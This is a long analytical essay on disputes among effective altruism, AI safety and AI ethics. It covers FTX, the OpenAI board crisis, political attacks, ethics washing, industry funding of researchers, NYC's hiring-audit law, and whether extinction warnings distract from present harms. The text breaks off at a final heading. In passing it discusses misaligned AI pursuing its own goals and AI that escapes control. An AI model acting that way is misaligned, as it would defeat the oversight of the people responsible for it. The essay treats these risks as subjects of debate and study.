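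### FTX, the OpenAI board and the companies that build AI

Sam Bankman-Fried, who had been effective altruism's most famous donor, was convicted of stealing billions of dollars from FTX's customers and sentenced to 25 years in prison. The most serious criticism of the movement is that its way of reasoning encouraged the theft.

In a March 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen offered Sam Bankman-Fried an imaginary bet with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance of destroying the only one. Bankman-Fried said that, with some caveats, he would take it and keep playing. After ten rounds of double or nothing, the expected number of Earths would be about 1.2, but the chance that any Earth still existed would be about one in 800. Someone willing to take such bets might also bet his customers' money.

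Effective altruists reply that leading members had warned against doing harm for the greater good. Bankman-Fried may also have been insincere. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* says he admitted to a journalist after the collapse that his altruism had been a cover for seeking wealth and power. If so, the fraud is weak evidence about what the movement's ideas lead people to do. It still counts against the judgement of the movement's leaders, several of whom had heard warnings about his conduct years earlier, according to a 2023 report in *Time*. Their judgement matters to AI safety mainly because some of the same people decided which researchers and organisations got money.

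In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Two of the four directors who dismissed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Critics saw the dismissal as an attempt by effective altruists to wreck a successful company because of their fears about AI, and The Standard still calls it an "in-house coup" led by safety-focused colleagues. Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) says many of the company's safety staff were early adherents of effective altruism.

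However, the law firm WilmerHale concluded that the board dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI commissioned the investigation and published only a summary, but Toner, who had no reason to protect Altman, also described a problem of honesty and said the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. The crisis is better evidence that the board's power to dismiss the chief executive was a weak safeguard, since the board could not make the dismissal last once staff and investors opposed it.

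The best-supported criticism is that people who warned about AI also founded and financed the companies building it. OpenAI's backers included Elon Musk, who feared leaving the technology to Google. Dario Amodei later left OpenAI because he thought it was not taking the dangers seriously enough, and co-founded Anthropic. According to ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026), donors from effective altruism funded Anthropic when it was starting out. FTX invested about $500 million in the company.

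Effective altruists who helped develop AI argue that somebody would have built powerful AI anyway, so it was better for careful people to be among the leaders. Nobody can check what would have happened without them. *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, an editorial from *The Economist* reprinted by the *Hindustan Times*, argues that effective altruists gained some control over AI but probably accelerated it by creating more competition. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*, the computer scientist Cal Newport makes the development of dangerous AI sound less inevitable. He thinks the danger comes from a narrow type of system, an agent that runs for days with powerful tools and little supervision, which companies like Anthropic are choosing to develop.

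The people running these companies may be hypocrites and still be right about the risk. Their conduct is a reason to doubt their promises to be careful, and so a reason for outside supervision, which both Gebru and an AI safety researcher could support.

### Sankar and the political right

Until about 2023, the best-known critics of AI safety's ties to effective altruism, longtermism and rationalism were AI ethicists and others who worried about inequality or the power of technology companies. In September 2026, the Trump administration and its allies joined the criticism after the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reports that the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". President Trump said the idea of an AI takeover was a hoax.

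Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells software to the US military, gave the most developed version of the argument. In an essay for The Free Press, he accused effective altruists of causing an unfounded panic and trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans. He used Bankman-Fried as an example of how talk of protecting humanity can hide self-interest. ABC Color also reports that he compared AI safety to Marxism-Leninism in a post. He argued that safety advocates claim special knowledge of what will probably happen to humanity, as Lenin's followers did of where history was going, and that both groups conclude that a small enlightened group must restrict everyone else for their own good.

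Sankar's complaint is close to Cremer and Kemp's. But pointing out that the people worried about AI are an elite does not show that the panic is unfounded, and leaving the decisions to companies would also let a small group make them. Cremer and Kemp wanted the public to have more say over risky technologies, which could easily lead to more restrictions than Sankar would accept.

Other attacks from the right concern whose interests count. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) describes a memo that circulated in the White House, in which a Trump political adviser accused the movement of putting foreigners before citizens, shrimp before families and hypothetical future people before the living. The last objection resembles one from the left. In *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*, conservative blogger DataRepublican similarly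 objects to spending a billion dollars on a future AI catastrophe instead of on children with malaria. But most children who die of malaria are foreigners, so a donor who accepted the memo's first objection would also have little reason to help them.

Part of the criticism rests on personal connections. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* alleges a premeditated campaign for government limits. It links two non-profits to effective altruism through their leaders' former jobs and political donations, or through their funders. Both had supported an open letter on slowing AI that 1,300 laboratory employees signed. Such ties can show who helped to organise the letter, but not that its signatories were insincere. The article also names Jaan Tallinn as the current leader of the Future of Life Institute, but according to The Standard, Max Tegmark heads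 it.

Critics also accuse AI companies of exaggerating the danger so that regulation will crush their smaller rivals. Mowshowitz replies that AI companies discourage their employees from talking about existential risk, and that some employees have resigned in order to speak. This makes it unlikely that the warnings are just marketing, though a company could discourage alarming interviews and still welcome a law that its rivals can't afford to follow. In *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) reports that critics of the administration see its campaign as a distraction from the public's growing concern about AI.

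### Hendrycks and the utilitarians

The same month, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argued in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) that some effective altruists might be too willing to risk human extinction. This is almost the opposite of Sankar's criticism that they worry about it too much.

Hendrycks criticises total utilitarianism, the view that people should create the greatest possible sum of wellbeing, whoever experiences it. If AI systems became conscious and could experience far more pleasure than people from the same resources, a total utilitarian would have a reason to give them almost everything. He cites a paper in which Bostrom and Carl Shulman discuss a compromise that gives such beings 99.99 per cent of resources and leaves humans the rest.

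Hendrycks also points out that Bostrom's institute at Oxford sometimes distinguished "x-risk", a threat to intelligent life that originated on Earth, with AI counted as such life, from "hx-risk", a threat to humans. A future in which happy machines replace everyone would be a disaster for humans but might hardly count as an x-risk. Hendrycks thinks people with such values have too much influence at AI companies, especially Anthropic, and that leaving AI to them would be "profoundly undemocratic". He suggests the government could eventually block their influence.

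Hendrycks has thin evidence that these views are common. Researcher Andrew Critch estimates that about 10 per cent of AI professionals would accept human extinction because AI would be morally superior, but this is one person's estimate. David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity (openparliament.ca), and Hendrycks quotes a few who have said similar things. But he ties Anthropic's leaders to utilitarianism largely through friendships, marriages and past membership of effective altruism, and he concedes that possibly none of them would endorse human extinction.

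Effective altruism also doesn't require utilitarianism. In Mounk's *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, MacAskill, a co-founder of the movement, says people sometimes confuse the two. Even a total utilitarian has good reasons to fear a misaligned AI. It would pursue whatever goal it happened to have rather than anyone's happiness, and it might not be conscious.

Hendrycks's alternative, "Eigenism", weights concern for others by how closely connected they are to oneself. This fits how most parents feel about their children, but a recruiter who cared more about applicants connected to her might hire people like herself, as the hiring model did. Hendrycks denies that the theory supports racism, but AI ethicists would want to know exactly what prevents it from doing so.

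His point about definitions doesn't depend on what anyone at Anthropic believes. If a charity promises to reduce existential risk, a donor should ask whether it means to protect humans or only intelligent life of some kind.

### What changed after the criticism

Several people at Anthropic have publicly distanced themselves from effective altruism. Curi and Caputo quote Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who told *Wired* in 2025 that she did not identify with the term, and the philosopher Amanda Askell, who said effective altruism was not a theme of the organisation. Dario Amodei has said he is not a member. However, Scribner notes that *Time* found deep ties to the movement among the company's early staff and funders, and Holden Karnofsky now works there.

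*The Soul of EA Is in Trouble*, a post on the effective altruism movement's own forum, describes a "tidal wave" of people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. It suggests they want to build organisations and political alliances too large for a niche ideology. Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism* instead says many people gave up the name because of scandals, above all FTX.

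Both explanations are plausible, and the dates don't show which is right. FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days later. The movement's name became an embarrassment just as governments and the public began to care about AI safety. The attacks of September 2026 came too late to explain what Daniela Amodei said in 2025.

Effective altruists have also tried to separate their movement from AI safety. *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (Khaleej Times, 2026) quotes Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, telling AFP that it would be "false to say EA is AI safety". He said global health and development had received much more of the movement's money for many years.

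Some safety researchers now describe the risks more broadly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) covers malicious use, competition between developers and failures inside organisations as well as AI that escapes control. *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same* (Grace, 2026) treats mass unemployment and extinction as basically one issue. *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI* (2026), an essay for 80,000 Hours by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, argues that making AI go well involves much more than survival.

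Critics may have helped broaden AI safety's concerns, but AI systems also became more useful to criminals and better at people's jobs, which would have been reason enough. The added concerns are mostly about very large-scale harm. They bring AI safety closer to Lazar and Nelson's concern with institutions than to concern for individuals, such as a job applicant rejected by a hiring model.

Concern about extinction has spread to scientists from outside the movement. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, began leading public warnings after ChatGPT's release. In September 2026, leading AI pioneers backed an Anthropic researcher's warning about extinction, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Their support makes it hard to dismiss the worry as an effective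 altruist belief, though LeCun, who has the same credentials, considers it overblown.

The movement may have influenced their judgement. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who was at first sceptical of AI as a cause, told AFP that nobody would take the issue very seriously today without the pioneers of AI safety. Hinton, however, attributed his own change of mind to what large language models had become able to do.

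## Criticism of AI ethics: principles, corporate influence and narrow metrics

AI ethicists themselves made most of the important criticisms of AI ethics, whereas many of AI safety's critics had never worked in AI safety. The ethicists complained that their field's principles had no force, that technology companies had too much influence over its research, and that its measures of fairness left out too much.

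### Eighty-four sets of principles

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found 84 documents setting out ethical principles for AI, 88 per cent of them issued after 2016. Companies wrote 19 and government agencies 18. Transparency appeared in 73 documents and justice or fairness in 68, but no principle appeared in all of them, and the same word often meant different things in different documents. For example, data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main advocates of audits as a way to make AI more transparent, while companies mostly suggested technical solutions.

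The lists resembled the four principles of medical ethics, which tell doctors to respect patients' autonomy, avoid harm, do good and act justly. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that principles work in medicine because of four things that AI development lacks:

- *A common aim.* Doctors have a duty to put the patient first. The people who build a hiring model work for a company, and the applicants are not even its customers.
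- *A professional history.* Medicine rewrote its rules after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which US researchers left black men with syphilis untreated. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable account of what a good developer does.
- *Proven methods.* Hospitals have ethics committees and precedents for difficult cases. A developer who has to make the hiring model "fair" must choose between conflicting measures, and the principle doesn't help her to choose.
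- *Accountability.* A negligent doctor can lose her licence, but software developers rarely need one.

Mittelstadt cites some evidence that principles alone change little. In one study, the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. A meta-analysis of codes in many occupations found no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless an organisation made the code part of its culture and actively enforced it.

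Medicine had centuries of professional ethics before Tuskegee, and they did not prevent it, so the comparison may be unfair to a young field. Medicine improved because governments and professional bodies created rules and penalties. Mittelstadt wanted something similar for AI, starting with licences for developers of high-risk systems such as police facial recognition.

### Ethics washing and ethics bashing

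*Ethics washing* means using talk of ethics to look responsible or avoid regulation without changing conduct. *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (Wagner, 2018) describes a conference where a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved. DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, which she blamed on the British government.

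Wagner made a similar complaint about the European Commission, which planned to base ethical guidelines for AI on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. People already have those rights in law, so turning them into guidelines could make them seem optional. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger went further and warned in Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019) that companies were paying for academic research to create an illusion of action and so stall regulation.

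Wagner proposed six minimum criteria for distinguishing a serious ethics effort from ethics washing. A company should involve outsiders early and regularly, allow independent oversight, explain how it reaches decisions and justify its choice of values. It should not treat its ethical commitments as a substitute for human rights, and it should say what happens when those commitments conflict with the law.

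In April 2019, Google cancelled an outside council to advise it on AI ethics, about a week after announcing it. Critics had objected to one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because she opposed transgender rights. The council brought in outsiders, as Wagner recommended, but it would have provided little oversight whoever its members were, because it could only give advice and Google could abolish it at will.

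Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, agreed that ethics washing was increasing but thought the backlash had begun to discredit moral philosophy too. She used "ethics bashing" to describe how critics equated "ethics" with company boards and voluntary codes, or dismissed it as ivory-tower theorising. Moral philosophy can be used to question any arrangement, including self-regulation, and anyone who calls a company's principles a façade already has some view of how the company ought to behave. Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, added that criticising AI can become a way to avoid our own responsibility for the values it embodies.

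### Who pays the ethicists

*The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019), an essay by Rodrigo Ochigame in The Intercept, argues that technology companies promoted "ethical AI" to avoid legal limits on their products. Ochigame worked for 14 months in the AI ethics group of Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab. A government can leave a technology unregulated, require technical adjustments that cost companies little, or restrict or ban the technology. Companies tend to accept the first two policies and oppose the third. In 2019, for example, San Francisco and three other cities banned facial recognition, while Microsoft lobbied for milder laws that would require tests for bias.

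Ochigame's most detailed evidence concerns a 2018 California bill that expanded the use of risk scores in deciding whom to jail before trial. The Partnership on AI, which five technology companies had founded, drafted minimum requirements for using the scores responsibly. Ochigame and several colleagues had concluded from their research that courts should not use the scores at all, and they urged Ito to leave the Partnership. In a private message, Ito complained that the Partnership's members "water down stuff we try to say", but the Media Lab remained a member.

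The emails show that an industry group preferred adjusting the scores to abandoning them. They are weaker evidence of a commercial motive because, as Ochigame acknowledges, none of the Partnership's major companies sold these tools. Ochigame's claim that a corporate lobby "conjured" the whole field goes too far. Friedman and Nissenbaum were writing about bias in software in 1996, and *Gender Shades* embarrassed two of the Partnership's founders.

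Company money can still affect which concerns become research programmes. Cynthia Dwork, who led the work on treating similar people similarly, told Ochigame that discriminatory advertising had long worried her. She also said that managers at Microsoft, her employer, encouraged the research because the company was developing an advertising system and wanted it "free of regulatory problems".

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, tried to measure the industry's financial ties to researchers. They compared technology companies with the tobacco industry, which paid for research to look responsible and create doubt about the dangers of smoking. They searched the websites and CVs of tenure-track computer scientists at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto for grants or awards from large technology companies:

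| Researchers | Number with known funding | Number funded by large technology companies |
|---|---|---|
| All computer scientists | 149 | 77 (52%) |
| Those working on AI | 83 | 48 (58%) |
| Those with at least one AI ethics paper | 33 | 19 (58%) |

Of the 33 ethics researchers, 32 (97 per cent) had a financial tie if funding during a doctorate and any past job at such a company are included. The study found too little information about another 16. If none of those 16 had ties, the two figures for ethics researchers would fall to 39 and 65 per cent.

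The ethics researchers were no more likely to have direct funding than AI researchers in general, which suggests that companies were funding AI research as a whole rather than singling out ethicists. The study also excludes the many AI ethicists in law, philosophy and social science departments.

Abdalla and Abdalla think researchers who need money will choose questions that funders like, even if nobody asks them to. They don't claim that companies deliberately distort research. The effect they describe is plausible, but counting grants can't show that it happens. A better test would compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded researchers, for instance by checking how often each group recommends banning a system.

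### Stochastic parrots and the departures from Google

In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's ethical AI team. With Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major, they wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which appeared at FAccT in March 2021. The four researchers described a language model as a system that strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. They argued that text from the internet overrepresents some people's views, and that developers were collecting too much of it to know what it contained. They also argued that training large models used a lot of energy, harming people who would benefit little from the models. They wanted developers to weigh these harms first and to choose and document their data carefully.

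Google and Gebru disagree about why she left in December 2020. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, wrote to staff that the paper had reached internal reviewers a day before its deadline, although they needed two weeks. He said the paper ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. According to Dean, Gebru said she would leave on an agreed date unless Google met certain conditions, including telling her who had reviewed the paper, and Google accepted her resignation.

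Gebru says Google fired her. By her account, a manager told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees, and at first would not explain why. She set out her conditions for staying and offered to discuss a leaving date after her holiday. Google instead ended her employment immediately, citing an email in which she had told colleagues that the company's diversity efforts were pointless.

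Dean's criticism had some substance. He and other researchers later calculated that one energy estimate the paper quoted was about 88 times too high. But peer reviewers and later papers usually deal with such errors. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said internal reviewers had only ever checked his papers for sensitive material, never for the quality of the literature review. Whether or not Gebru resigned, Google had an interest in large language models and had tried to stop its own ethicists from publishing a paper critical of them.

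Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential documents and employees' private data out of the company. According to news reports, she had been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship, which it had accepted in each of its first three years. In December 2021 Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), with money from charitable foundations, to give researchers who criticise technology companies a place to work outside them.

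### Five traps for fairness research

Selbst, the lawyer who had worked with Barocas on discrimination law, and four colleagues criticised fairness research for separating software from its social setting. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) named five "abstraction traps", all of which could affect the hiring model:

- *Framing trap:* researchers leave out part of the system that determines whether the outcome is fair. The model might score men and women equally well, but recruiters might overrule it more often when it recommends a woman.
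- *Portability trap:* someone reuses a tool in a setting it does not fit. The company might sell its model to a hospital, where the best nurses have quite different CVs.
- *Formalism trap:* researchers treat a formula as the whole meaning of fairness. Error rates might be equal, but a rejected applicant still has no way to learn the reason or appeal.
- *Ripple effect trap:* researchers ignore how a tool changes the people around it. Recruiters might stop reading CVs that the model scores badly.
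- *Solutionism trap:* researchers assume the best answer is a technology. If women leave the company because of its working hours, a better model won't help much.

*Science and Technology Studies*, a teaching text about the traps, warns that components that seem fair in isolation may not form a fair system. Suppose a company uses one model that shows a job advert to women at 85 per cent of the rate for men, and another that invites female applicants to interview at 85 per cent of the rate for male applicants. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 80 per cent as a warning sign, so each model passes. But if men and women who see the advert are equally likely to apply, women's overall chance of an interview is only 72 per cent of men's.

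The traps are a useful checklist, but they don't provide a way to decide how much to include in a study, and no study can include everything that affects who gets a job.

In *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022), Birhane, Ruane and colleagues examined whether the field's research dealt with the people AI harms. They analysed 526 papers published between 2018 and 2021 at FAccT and AIES, another AI ethics conference. Of these, 52 per cent were "concrete", meaning that they discussed real applications or particular groups of people. Forty per cent did not mention any effect of AI systems on people, and another 31 per cent mentioned unequal effects only weakly. In many papers, researchers used ProPublica's COMPAS data to make predictions fairer without asking why police arrest some people more readily, or whether courts should use such predictions.

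These figures make the field look more detached than it was. The annotators read only each paper's abstract, introduction and conclusion or discussion, so they may have missed some examples. They also labelled a paper "abstract" if it treated fairness mainly as mathematics. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem on risk scores is mathematical, but it helped explain a dispute about real defendants.

The share of AI ethics papers that dealt substantially with unequal effects also rose, from 12 per cent in 2018 to 37 per cent in 2021. This probably took the field further from AI safety. Birhane and colleagues gave "threats from super-intelligence" as an example of the hypothetical questions that can distract from existing harm, and a paper about a machine nobody has built would have been unlikely to count as concrete.

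### The complaint from AI safety

Some people in AI safety dismiss corporate ethics work as public relations, or say that advice such as "be fair" is too vague to build into a model. Mittelstadt would agree with much of this. But safety organisations have published equally general principles. The 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues counted include OpenAI's charter and the Future of Life Institute's Asilomar principles. People also disagree about what an aligned system should do, just as they disagree about what is fair. Safety research can improve a company's image too.

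AI ethicists have also given advice specific enough to act on. *Gender Shades* showed companies which faces their software misclassified, and they reduced the errors. Other advice can be just as specific but applies to the organizations using a model rather than to the model itself, such as a rule that employers must let every rejected applicant appeal to a person.

### Testing New York's bias-audit law

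AI ethicists increasingly studied power and working conditions as well as software. DAIR, for example, has supported a project in which people who label data for AI companies investigate their own workplaces. Ethicists also turned to auditing, and some governments made audits compulsory. According to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Europe's Digital Services Act requires audits of very large online platforms, but New York City has the most developed audit requirement.

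New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, covers software that substantially helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Employers may use such software only if it has had an independent bias audit within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. Fines start at $500 (*Designing for Ethical AI*, 2026).

The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* by dividing each group's selection rate by that of the most successful group. If the software gives scores rather than decisions, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, who worked for a company that sells audits, argued in *Local Law 144* (2023) that this measure can't reliably detect bias.

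Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, meaning the two groups have equal rates. But the employer might interview only the top 20 scorers, who could all be men.

The city's rules also don't specify whether the audit should cover the software alone or the whole hiring process, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. An auditor who tests only the software could fall into the framing trap. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes adding checks on how the employer manages the system and assesses its risks. Even with these checks, an employer could publish a poor result and keep using the software, because the law sets no minimum ratio.

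Only 19 audits appeared in the law's first six months. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright, Jacob Metcalf and colleagues, reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law. Some may not have used such software, and others could decide for themselves that it played too small a part in their decisions for the law to apply. An outsider can't tell these employers from those that ignored the law.

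A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's summary, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the city had trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that state auditors found 17 possible violations among 32 companies, while the city had found one.

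The law has still given outsiders some published results to examine. But Mittelstadt's point about codes of ethics also applies to laws, since an employer that expects nobody to check has little reason to comply. If employers had to register their hiring software with the city, inspectors would at least know which employers to check.

### The campaign against "woke AI"

In the United States, the federal government became hostile to much of this work in 2025. On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked a 2023 order whose requirements included guidance on auditing AI decisions about public benefits. In March, *Wired* reported that scientists working with the US AI Safety Institute had received new instructions to reduce "ideological bias", which no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness". The change affected both fields. The National Science Foundation also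 cancelled hundreds of grants that year, many for work on diversity or misinformation.

In July 2025 Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that required agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It described diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts AI, and gave the example of a model that had changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and Vikings. Google had apologised in 2024 for similar pictures from its Gemini model. But that error came from a crude attempt to make the pictures diverse, so it doesn't discredit tests for discrimination in hiring or policing. The term "ideologically neutral" is also at least as contested as "fair", and agencies had until March 2026 to write it into their purchasing rules.

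Another order, from April 2025, may matter more for the hiring model because it directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact law, the legal basis for much of the research that compares groups. In December, a further order criticised Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination and set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

But the president can't repeal Title VII by executive order, and rejected applicants can still sue. Derek Mobley says employers using Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed him to pursue an age discrimination claim on behalf of other applicants over 40.

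## Whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms

The main dispute between AI safety and AI ethics is over whether warnings of human extinction distract the public, donors and governments from the harm AI is already doing. Many AI ethicists believe they do. Researchers can test at least parts of this claim, because it is about cause and effect.

### What would have to be true

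The claim depends on three premises:

- People have limited attention, money and political effort to spend on the problems of AI.
- Warnings of extinction use up some of it.
- Without the warnings, people would have spent it on present harms.

A newspaper story about superintelligence draws attention away from present harms if it replaces coverage of them. Applicants rejected by a hiring model lose something if the editor drops an investigation of that model to make room for the story, but not if she drops a celebrity interview. The story might even help them by making readers curious about other AI systems. Häggström makes the same point about whole fields. More attention to AI safety could interest people in the effects of AI generally, and some of that interest could spill over to AI ethics.

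Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed a more detailed version of the claim from articles, blogs and interviews. In this version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, and lets technology executives who argue for self-regulation dominate policy discussions. It also helps companies steer public debate towards future risks and leads politicians to write laws about future systems. The remaining premise is that these effects distract people from present harms.

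For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI, for example, did grow almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. But they think the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it attracted investors and also made more people worry about extinction. They conclude that the distraction claim is "largely unsupported".

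That seems fair about the evidence critics had offered, but several of Swoboda and colleagues' replies show only that the warnings need not distract anyone. For instance, they point out that technology executives were already powerful, but powerful executives can still find the warnings useful. They also accept that the warnings could cause some distraction. One of the seven researchers, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the best-known of these warnings, and this is a reason to check their argument carefully but not to reject it.

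Some safety researchers claim the opposite, that work on present harms takes effort away from preventing a catastrophe. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) compares this worry to the one about rearranging deckchairs on the Titanic. Häggström expected to find as many complaints from safety researchers as from ethicists, but found few. Geoffrey Hinton has called the replacement of humans by more intelligent machines a more serious threat than discrimination, but added that people urgently need to confront discrimination. According to Häggström, safety researchers rarely object to what ethicists study, but they do object when ethicists tell them to stop talking about extinction. He is mostly on the safety side himself, and researchers who already get plenty of attention have less reason to complain.

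Showing that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms would not settle which field deserves that attention. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute dismissed extinction by AI as a "ghost story". Any money spent on it is wasted if she is right, but some money and attention should shift to it from present harms if the risk is as serious as Häggström believes.

### From Crawford's essay to Bletchley Park

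In a 2016 New York Times essay, *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem*, Kate Crawford, who later co-founded AI Now, called warnings by people like Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". She wrote that these warnings had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences, and that the loudest voices in the debate were affluent white men. She suggested that for them the biggest threat might be an "artificially intelligent apex predator", whereas people who already faced discrimination were facing the threats now.

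The quarrel became much more public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They warned about nonhuman minds that might replace us, but also about propaganda and the loss of jobs. They wanted audits, watermarks on synthetic media and liability for harm caused by AI. The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May, but no leading laboratory paused training.

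The first work cited in the letter's footnotes is "Stochastic Parrots", the paper at the centre of Timnit Gebru's dispute with Google. In a reply published by Gebru's institute, DAIR (2023), Gebru and her three co-authors agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, including the exploitation of workers, the theft of data and the concentration of power. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products do, and they wanted the people most affected, such as gig workers and migrants under surveillance at borders, to have a say.

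The reply overstates its case a little, because propaganda was already causing harm and liability would help people harmed by today's systems. But the letter did not mention exploited workers or stolen data. Its proposal that companies stop building larger models also would not have helped someone whom an existing model had rejected for a job.

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that more than 350 people had signed it, including Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The statement mentioned no present harms. In response, *Nature* argued in an editorial that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*).

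That November, Britain invited governments and AI companies to a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. More than 100 organisations and individuals objected in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak* lists Amnesty International, AI Now and the American trade union federation AFL-CIO among the signatories. According to UNI Global Union, they complained that the summit was a closed event, "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks. Kate Bell of Britain's Trades Union Congress pointed out that AI already influenced who got hired and fired.

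The summit's agreement was broader than its critics feared. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) includes the protection of human rights among the countries' aims. The countries warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, but according to a UK government press release they also noted bias and privacy.

Swoboda and colleagues defend the summit's emphasis by comparing it to climate summits, which give global warming priority over habitat loss. The comparison depends on extinction being an international problem and discrimination a local one. But discrimination can be international too, since a company can sell the same biased hiring model in thirty countries. The comparison is also no answer to the complaint about the guest list, because the organisers could have excluded trade unions from a summit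 on present harms as well.

### More than two camps

Journalists usually described these events as a fight between two camps. Bristow and colleagues think this description is inaccurate and makes the hostility worse. They detail the stereotypes of each camp only in order to reject them, and they withheld some of their references to protect the individuals involved.

They argue that people's views differ on many separate questions, such as how soon AI could do most paid work, whether powerful models should be open to everyone and how much developers can control what happens. Someone's answer to one question doesn't reliably predict their answers to the others. The labels "safety" and "ethics" don't clearly separate the camps either, because longtermism is an ethical view and biased police software affects the safety of the people the police stop.

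People who work on AI safety and people who work on ethics both signed the pause letter. Stuart Russell and the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute signed it, and so did Danielle Allen, who directed an ethics centre at Harvard, and Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics.

Bristow and colleagues do find some real differences. People close to the safety stereotype think it will eventually be possible to build AI that nobody can control, while those close to the ethics stereotype think this is very unlikely in the foreseeable future. The first group also mostly wants to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while the second tends to give priority to people who are already badly off. These differences would remain even if both fields had unlimited money.

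Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, count accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, as a third group alongside critical scholars and people worried about extinction. This matters for the claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, because when either concern loses attention, the other may not gain it.

Bristow and colleagues also explain why AI companies might welcome talk of extinction. It makes their products look powerful, which attracts staff and investors. It may also let them call for regulation of future systems while avoiding rules for the ones they sell now. Swoboda and colleagues reply that frightening the public would be a risky strategy, because it would probably lead to more regulation of current systems too. Each argument could be right about different companies, or about the same company at different times.

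### What headlines do to public concern

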